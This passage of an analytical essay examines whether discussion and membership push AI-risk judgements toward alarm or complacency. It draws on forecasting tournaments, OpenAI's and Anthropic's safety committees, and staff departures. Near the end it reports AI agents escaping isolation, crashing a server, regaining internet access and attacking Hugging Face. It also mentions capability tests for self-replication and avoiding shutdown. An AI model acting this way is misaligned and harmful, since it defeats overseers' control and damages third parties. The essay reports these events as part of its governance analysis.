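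A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51 per cent of the experts left before the end, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

The organisers, Avital Morris and the institute, wrote afterwards that they had expected argument to bring the two sides to similar probabilities, but it did not. Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh, and another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A release committee that meets in person might come closer to agreement.

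*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they expected other participants' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. A safety reviewer who similarly overestimated colleagues' concern might mistake their silence for agreement.

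The two sides hardly disagreed about the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both put at about 0.004 per cent. For asteroids, they could consult a long geological record. This resembles the older finding that opposed groups converge most easily on obscure facts, although here the two sides agreed without needing to be persuaded.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more guidance. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were AI experts who were concerned about AI. They read background papers, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median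 concerned participant 31.

The table shows how far each side moved in the two projects. The tournament's question was about extinction, while the collaboration's also covered a permanent collapse of civilisation.

| Project | Participants | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | 0.5 per cent | 0.38 per cent |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | 6 per cent | 3 per cent |
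| Collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | 0.10 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Concerned | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |

Whether the sides converged depends partly on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the tournament, the gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate went from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. In the collaboration, the concerned participants' estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The sceptics had little to do with the fall in the concerned group's estimate from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

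Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But they started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory, while the concerned participants reasoned that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Their estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned participants.

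Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but they thought it about 1 per cent likely. The participants' figures implied that learning the answer would, on average, close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap.

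Another informative crux for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because people trust their peers to have noticed something new, though it can't rule out that they are simply deferring to them. Either way, members of a camp who take cues from each other like this will tend to be right or wrong together.

### Why a stalemate isn't a test of polarization

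Both projects set out to bring opposite sides together, so their failure to agree neither contradicts nor supports the Colorado experiment with like-minded groups.

In its second stage, the tournament did put people in something closer to like-minded groups. On the composition view, the experts' median should have risen above 6 per cent while they talked among themselves, and the superforecasters' should have fallen below 0.5 per cent. But Karger's figures compare only the first stage with the last. If the experts' median had risen to 9 per cent in their own teams and then fallen to 3 after they met the superforecasters, those figures would not show the rise. The institute collected forecasts at every stage, so a researcher with the data could check. The test would be imperfect because the organisers grouped people by background, so an AI expert who wasn't worried could have been placed with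 several who were.

The two projects are more informative about mixed groups. Unlike the undergraduates in the experiments with opposed subgroups, the forecasters barely moved towards each other, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuasion. They behaved more like the appeals judges in abortion and capital punishment cases. So I expect that adding a dissenter to a committee would do little by itself when the question is whether AI threatens humanity.

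Membership matters even if nobody changes their mind, because the members' starting opinions then decide the outcome. Suppose a committee of five reports its median estimate, and each member holds the final median view of their own group in the tournament. With three AI experts and two superforecasters, the committee reports a 3 per cent chance of extinction. If a superforecaster replaces one of the experts, the estimate falls to 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of what it was.

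*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for the danger of future biological catastrophes. According to 80,000 Hours, its results on whether faster science is worth the risk are very different with the superforecasters' forecasts than with the experts'.

### Who turned out to be right

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this result a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, the experts had given the actual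 outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

Both groups erred in the same direction on a subject that safety committees care about, so a panel drawn from both would still have been surprised, even though the experts did better.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for instance, though the experts' forecasts were less accurate on the cost of clean hydrogen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

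Accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risk, which may be the most useful result for anyone choosing a committee. Picking the best short-term forecasters wouldn't make a committee more or less worried about that risk, and the result gives no reason to think that either the worried or the relaxed have better judgement. This could change in 2030, when many more of the questions will have answers.

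The institute has since started panels that survey the same experts repeatedly. It has so far found that superforecasters and specialists hold fairly similar views on whether AI will make biological attacks and cyberattacks easier. Release committees spend much of their time on these dangers, so a mixed committee may be less divided than the stalemate over extinction suggests. Repeated surveys measure how much opinions change without discussion, as the control group did in the Finnish immigration experiment, but they don't measure the effect of discussion itself.

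### Asking the public

The tournament's organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. They then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

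Nothing anyone said in either project moved opinion nearly that much. The second version also asked for odds instead of percentages, which may explain part of the fall. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but the institute tested it only on the public. A safety committee might therefore report a much lower risk if its form gives a few examples of rare events than if it has a blank box for a percentage, whoever its members are.

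AI companies have sponsored public consultations of a different kind, about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a deliberative poll with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, without group discussion. Ordinary users have as much standing as engineers to decide how chatbots should behave, but neither exercise covered how likely a model is to cause severe harm. A company that pays for a forum can choose which of these questions to ask. Even a large shift in a deliberative poll would be weak evidence of how discussion affects like-minded specialists.

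### How invitations shape expert opinion

Experts in a survey may agree because of who was invited. Both of the institute's projects have this problem. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted and funded work on AI risk for years. In the collaboration, the concerned participants came through that movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. People who don't take part can also skew a sample, in either direction. Karger says three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they didn't think the risks were real, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on those risks to join.

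For *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked specialists whether leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 safety practices, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and hiring outside auditors. On average, 85 per cent agreed with each practice, and 4.5 per cent of all ratings expressed disagreement. The researchers had picked 92 people for their expertise and likely willingness to take part, and 51 replied. Of the 33 who allowed the researchers to name them, eleven worked at Google DeepMind. Staff at AI companies supported the practices more strongly than academics did. This is some evidence against the assumption that insiders resist safety measures, but it is weak because people can easily agree that companies "should" do something without committing to it.

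The respondents answered separately, so no discussion could have made them more extreme. They already agreed with each other, at least about general principles. Schuett and colleagues suggested that their results could inform the European standards for the AI Act. If a committee treated these 51 chosen specialists as representative of the whole field, its decisions would reflect any bias in who was chosen.

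A dispute in 2026 also raised the possibility that organisers shape opinions after sending out invitations. The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the February 2026 meeting, its organisers surveyed the participants, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 per cent. Forty-three of them thought the field should do more about people using AI to seize power, which was the clearest point of agreement.

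A critic described an "echo chamber" effect, in which the organisers invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled the participants and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. Several of the recommended memos argued for more work on seizures of power, the point on which the survey found most agreement. The critic estimated that the invitees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

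One of the organisers accepted that the meeting favoured certain views, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic suggested. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers ranked them by participants' votes, and some that they had promoted at first proved less popular than others. Many participants had probably completed the survey before reading much, and most would have thought about these questions long before. The organiser also stressed how widely participants disagreed, with estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranging from 5 to 95 per cent.

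I find the organiser's reply fairly convincing about the reading and less so about the invitations. Comparing the people who answered early with those who answered after reading the memos would give a rough idea of the memos' effect, but data from the people who came can't show what the uninvited would have said. Another commenter proposed checking whether each rival school of thought was represented by its fiercest critics of the consensus. The same check would suit a safety committee, since members who work for different employers can still all agree.

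The spread of answers is also some evidence for the expertise view's claim that specialists who share an aim can still disagree. The organisers published only one round of answers, so it is unclear whether the specialists would differ as much after a day of discussion.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the membership of groups judging AI risk and compared their decisions. Researchers could do this with a simple experiment. They would recruit people qualified to review AI models, give them the file on a real model and ask each for a private estimate of a specific harm. They would then randomly assign people to like-minded groups of six or to mixed groups with three members from each side. Other reviewers would read the same file and give two estimates without discussion, to show how much estimates change anyway.

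Each group would decide whether to release the model, and its members would give private estimates again that day and a month later. Researchers would then compare people who began on the same side but sat in different kinds of group. If worried reviewers became more worried in groups of their own and less worried in mixed groups, that would support the composition view. Giving half the groups a moderator and rules would test the procedure view at the same time. The files should cover older models whose record is now known, so that researchers could tell whether the estimates had become more or less accurate as they shifted.

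The main obstacle is size, because the chance of detecting a difference depends mainly on the number of groups. If like-minded and mixed groups differed by one standard deviation of the group results, about 17 groups of each kind would give a four-in-five chance of detecting it. At six reviewers per group, that is 204 people, somewhat more than the whole tournament recruited. If the difference were half as large, the experiment would need about 64 groups of each kind, or 768 people, not counting the reviewers who don't discuss anything or the groups with a moderator. There may not be that many qualified reviewers with the time, and the companies that employ most of them also hold the files.

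## Who decides on safety inside AI labs

Until somebody runs such an experiment, outsiders can study AI companies' committees only through their published rules, the people who join and leave them, and the few decisions that have become public. OpenAI has the longest public record, which includes court testimony, open letters and an audit by its critics. That doesn't mean its committees are worse than other companies'.

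### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the rules for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

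OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for a year and can be reappointed. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, so the other members can't outvote the chair.

Before a release, the SAG reads reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or different conditions for release. Its members are supposed to keep any demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership then decides and can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG, so the SAG cannot block a decision by delaying its recommendation.

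These rules allow a mixed group. OpenAI wants the SAG to offer "a diversity of perspectives", and one-year terms make it easy to bring in new people. But whoever holds the leadership role picks the members and the chair, makes the final decision, and could use the yearly reappointments to drop reviewers who cause delays. The SAG can also officially recommend releasing a model when every member except the chair is worried about it. No public evidence shows that either has happened.

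In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to regulators, considers the newer document weaker, partly because it doesn't make the SAG responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but because that framework leaves out this responsibility, the SAG's role seems to depend mainly on a promise that OpenAI is free to change.

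Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The April 2025 rules appear to be the latest public account of how the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works.

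### Anthropic's approvals and outside reviewers

At Anthropic, two people make the equivalent decision: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In-house specialists write a draft, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.

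Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) send their decision, the final report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it had five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic, and planned for them to elect a majority of its board within four years. In an ordinary review, the trustees hear about a decision after it has been made, but they can see from the internal feedback which objections failed to persuade the chief executive and the RSO.

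When comparison with rivals is a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. For example, Anthropic might argue that its model adds little danger because other companies have released similar ones. An extra check is sensible here because people who all work for the same company may find this argument particularly convincing.

OpenAI can lower its own safety requirements if a rival developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival did and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The conditions don't include approval by the board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

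Anthropic's rules for choosing external reviewers are the most detailed membership rules at either company. Reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and should know how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice and needs the trust's approval. The trust gained this power in April 2026, along with the right to request a review.

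These rules cover financial and personal ties but not opinions. In the FDA studies, removing the votes of members with financial ties rarely changed a committee's advice, so excluding such people may not change a reviewing panel's leaning much either. The experience requirement could even make reviewers' errors more correlated, because few people have tested advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and many of them probably learnt from one another and use similar tests.

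Anthropic must arrange an external review if the trust requests one. Otherwise, it must do so only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "a very high bar", and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the overall risk from it. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass the company, but come too late to influence the first decision. Anthropic hopes to schedule the review so that it finishes before the board and the trust consider the report.

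Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must see the complete risk report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the RSO.

### Google DeepMind

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company updated in April 2026. The previous version, from February 2025, had internal councils approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Its examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. Like the SAG, all three belong to the company being checked. The table leaves out Google DeepMind and compares the bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published rules are more specific about people and powers.

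| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Company leaders whom the chief executive or a designated person appoints for a year | Recommends; leadership decides |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI Foundation | Members of the Foundation's board | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | One member of staff | Decides with the chief executive |
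| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Trustees with no financial interest in the company | Must approve, as must the board, if the case depends heavily on rivals |

### From the 2023 board dispute to the Safety and Security Committee

The SSC grew out of a crisis that began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. On 20 November, Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, publicly said he regretted his part. Altman returned within days of his removal, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

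People still disagree about what the dispute was about. Some think directors who cared about safety tried to restrain a commercially minded chief executive, and lost because investors and employees had more power than the board. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) connects the dispute with concerns that OpenAI had strayed from its mission. Others think the directors and Altman had stopped trusting each other. A law firm's review supported this second account and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the board's decision. But the new board commissioned that review, and OpenAI published only a summary of it, in March 2024.

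Four people deliberating in secret could easily drift towards alarm. Sutskever's regret suggests that he wasn't firmly committed to the decision, though he may also have been reacting to the staff revolt. Nobody can tell whether discussion made the directors more extreme without knowing what each of them thought beforehand.

OpenAI's new board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), its first nine members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. They knew the models well, but the five employees had to give their opinions in front of their chief executive.

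Less than four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the staff were no longer members. The committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had become more independent of management but had lost most of its inside knowledge, and company leaders still briefed it on test results.

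Regulators strengthened the committee's position in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured to raise money more easily. California and Delaware accepted the plan on several conditions. The SSC would belong to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and could require safeguards or halt a release. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. All the other Foundation directors also sat on the company's board, so OpenAI had a year to find a second person to serve only on the Foundation's board.

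In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Not For Private Gain reports that he testified in May 2026, in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said that nobody had resisted. The committee's members work part-time, and the same audit found no public evidence that it had its own staff, so they may have to rely largely on evidence that the company prepares for them.

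### Paul Christiano and his published estimate

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He will recuse himself from all the center's model evaluations and from any of its other work that concerns OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to fill the second Foundation-only seat that the regulators required.

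In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Board members do not usually publish such estimates. He said the figures convey roughly how large he thinks the problem is and are not the output of a precise model. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

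Christiano's estimate places him clearly among the experts who are worried about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned experts' final median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. Christiano's estimate is for losing control of AI, which is a broader outcome because people might survive it, but his estimate covers only three years.

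His arrival makes the SSC more mixed only if the other members are less worried than he is. He disagrees with them if most would say 1 per cent, but if most would say 10, he makes the committee more like-minded and, on the composition view, more likely to drift towards alarm. The others don't appear to have published comparable estimates. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously they took these issues, which is slight evidence that they share some of his concern.

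The Foundation describes him as an independent voice, and he has spent years examining whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. While at OpenAI, he also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. He may therefore share some technical assumptions with the people he oversees, even when he disagrees with them about the danger.

### How a group can change without anyone changing their mind

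A company's make-up also changes in less visible ways, as people apply to employers whose aims they like, managers hire people they expect to work well with, and those who disagree most tend to leave. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider called this cycle attraction, selection and attrition, and argued that it makes an organisation's members more alike over time.

Suppose ten reviewers estimate the chance of severe harm from a model at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 20 per cent, and the company's limit is 10 per cent. The median is 5.5 per cent. If the three most worried reviewers resign, the median of the remaining seven is 4 per cent. If managers then replace them with people who would estimate 2, 3 and 4 per cent, the median falls to 3.5 per cent.

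Nobody in this example has changed their mind, so the fall isn't drift. But all ten members are now below the limit, so a mixed group has become a like-minded one. According to the composition view, their next discussion should push the estimate even lower. Turnover can therefore shift a group's judgement directly and also make later drift more likely.

Several departures from OpenAI fit the first half of that pattern. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control highly capable future AI, resigned in May 2024 within days of his co-lead, Sutskever. Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024), and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. In August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had badly depleted the staff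 working on the dangers of future AI. Fortune listed eight other people who had left, including John Schulman, whom OpenAI had put on the SSC three months earlier.

OpenAI also closed Leike's team when he left, and Gizmodo reports that an apparent successor, the Mission Alignment team, disbanded in February 2026. Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year later.

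People leave OpenAI and other AI companies for many reasons. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Sharma gave no specific reason but wrote of how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, which is quite a different worry from an AI system escaping control.

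Departures can also make the new employer more like-minded. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. If worried researchers keep making this move, disagreements that used to occur within OpenAI will instead occur between the two companies, whose committees don't meet with each other.

A resignation is only weak evidence about the views of the people who remain. OpenAI may have hired replacements who are equally worried about safety, and the news reports that list departures leave out new hires. To measure how resignations changed opinion at the lab, a researcher would need the views of everyone who joined, left or stayed.

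### The disputed reorganisation of the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this account, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

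Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams took responsibility for particular dangers. Nobody appears to have lost their job. The change may still affect the assessments, because a specialist in biological risk who used to hear objections from a cybersecurity colleague may now spend the day with people who have the same training. Constantin argues that no single team has a full view of the risks any more, though by OpenAI's account Jain could still have one.

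Splitting the work between specialists could help in one respect, because their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their conclusions separately. But this only helps if someone combines those conclusions, including the doubts behind them.

### Three dismissals and a petition

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Earlier reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

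The researchers gave a different account in a letter to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He says the company was still working out its rules while he tried to follow them. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material with other organisations and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press about AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

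The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. Charlie Bullock, an AI policy specialist quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), said that California generally protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private organisations. Bullock added that the lack of legal protection wouldn't by itself make the dismissals right.

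Even if the three researchers broke a clear rule, OpenAI lost people who were willing to press safety concerns. If they followed the rules as they then stood, the loss may be larger, because colleagues can't tell which conversations are safe. The researchers fear this has happened and wrote that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". A reviewer who stays but stops raising doubts affects a discussion much as a resignation would, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

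Other evidence suggests that concern about safety remains common at OpenAI. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The company has also adopted the phrase. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as joint action by AI companies and governments to ensure that safety keeps up with capability. But people who sign in support of a general aim may still disagree about whether to delay the next model, and the 51 specialists who backed 50 safety practices might have disagreed about this too.

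The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside.

### Which way have decisions moved?

The events before the Hugging Face break-in look like complacency. Not For Private Gain gives a timeline based on OpenAI's disclosures. From 12 May 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents later regained internet access and attacked Hugging Face.

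This resembles NASA's experience with the O-rings, where repeated anomalies without a disaster made the next one look acceptable. One OpenAI employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while". But staff may have been too relaxed from the start. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. If everyone made that mistake independently before any meeting, the problem was correlated error rather than drift.

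Weeks later, the company became more cautious. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

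OpenAI had new test results and had just suffered a serious break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as reasons for strengthening safeguards. A series of meetings could also have made the people in them more alarmed, but the test results and the break-in are enough to explain the change.

A higher risk estimate also didn't automatically lead to stricter behaviour. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should stop developing a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and said it planned to release Astra soon. It did introduce safeguards, including isolated testing and stronger protection for the model's files, but Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising them instead of following standards it had set in advance.

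Anthropic has also loosened its safety commitments while strengthening oversight. In its 2024 policy, the company promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this with narrower promises that depend partly on rivals. For instance, if Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Two months later, it gave the trust more power over external reviews.

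The record shows no consistent direction, and it is a biased sample. Outsiders hear about break-ins, resignations and lawsuits, but rarely about ordinary reviews in which reviewers read a file and change their minds slightly.

### Telling drift from commercial pressure

Drift comes from discussion, so it could happen even in a charity that sells nothing. Commercial pressure is a separate influence that can affect people who never meet, such as a reviewer who owns shares or an executive who fears losing customers to a rival. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Two directors who joined its boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

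A single move towards release could result from either commercial pressure or group drift, but the two should produce different patterns over many decisions. Commercial pressure will usually favour release, although it may favour caution after a scandal. Drift should go in the direction the group already leaned, whether towards release or caution.

Leike's account of his resignation fits commercial pressure better than drift towards a shared view. He described disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders for years, and there would have been less to disagree about if discussion had brought everyone's views closer together. But he was describing priorities across the company, not a committee meeting, and people content with those priorities had less reason to publish their opinions.

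Suppose a company releases a model with light safeguards and reports a 3 per cent chance of severe harm. The table lists five ways this could happen, with invented figures.

| What happened | Reviewers' median before discussion | Reviewers' median after discussion | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion made a relaxed group more relaxed | 6 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Somebody presented a reassuring new test | 6 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
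| Worry about a rival's launch influenced reviewers beforehand | 3 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| The most worried reviewers left last year | 3 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Managers overruled the reviewers | 6 per cent | 6 per cent | 3 per cent |

Outsiders see only the last column, which is the same in every row. Private estimates from before and after the meeting would show whether managers overruled their reviewers, but not whether a change in opinion was drift or a response to good evidence. Telling those two apart would also require knowing what people heard at the meeting. Detecting turnover or earlier pressure would require comparing the reviewers with former colleagues, or with qualified people who have no stake in the company.

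The companies' rules don't provide for publishing such information. OpenAI has promised to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, but mainly for internal use. Employees can request a summary, while the public receives test results and the reasons for a release, sometimes redacted. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the SSC delayed a release or required safeguards. Those disclosures would help show whether anyone was overruled, but not how members' opinions changed.

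Anthropic's board and trust are in a better position, because they receive the internal feedback colleagues wrote before the chief executive and the RSO approved the report. A trustee could check whether serious objections in that feedback led to new tests or were left out of the final version. This check would still miss doubts that reviewers kept to themselves. OpenAI's embedded assessors may be able to talk to such reviewers, but OpenAI has asked them to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, and hasn't publicly asked them to study how its committees reach a judgement.

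## Who writes AI standards

Opinions are even harder to trace on JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC don't publish its minutes or a list of its members. Under their code of conduct, participants who repeat what they heard at a meeting should not reveal a colleague's name or employer unless the colleague agrees.

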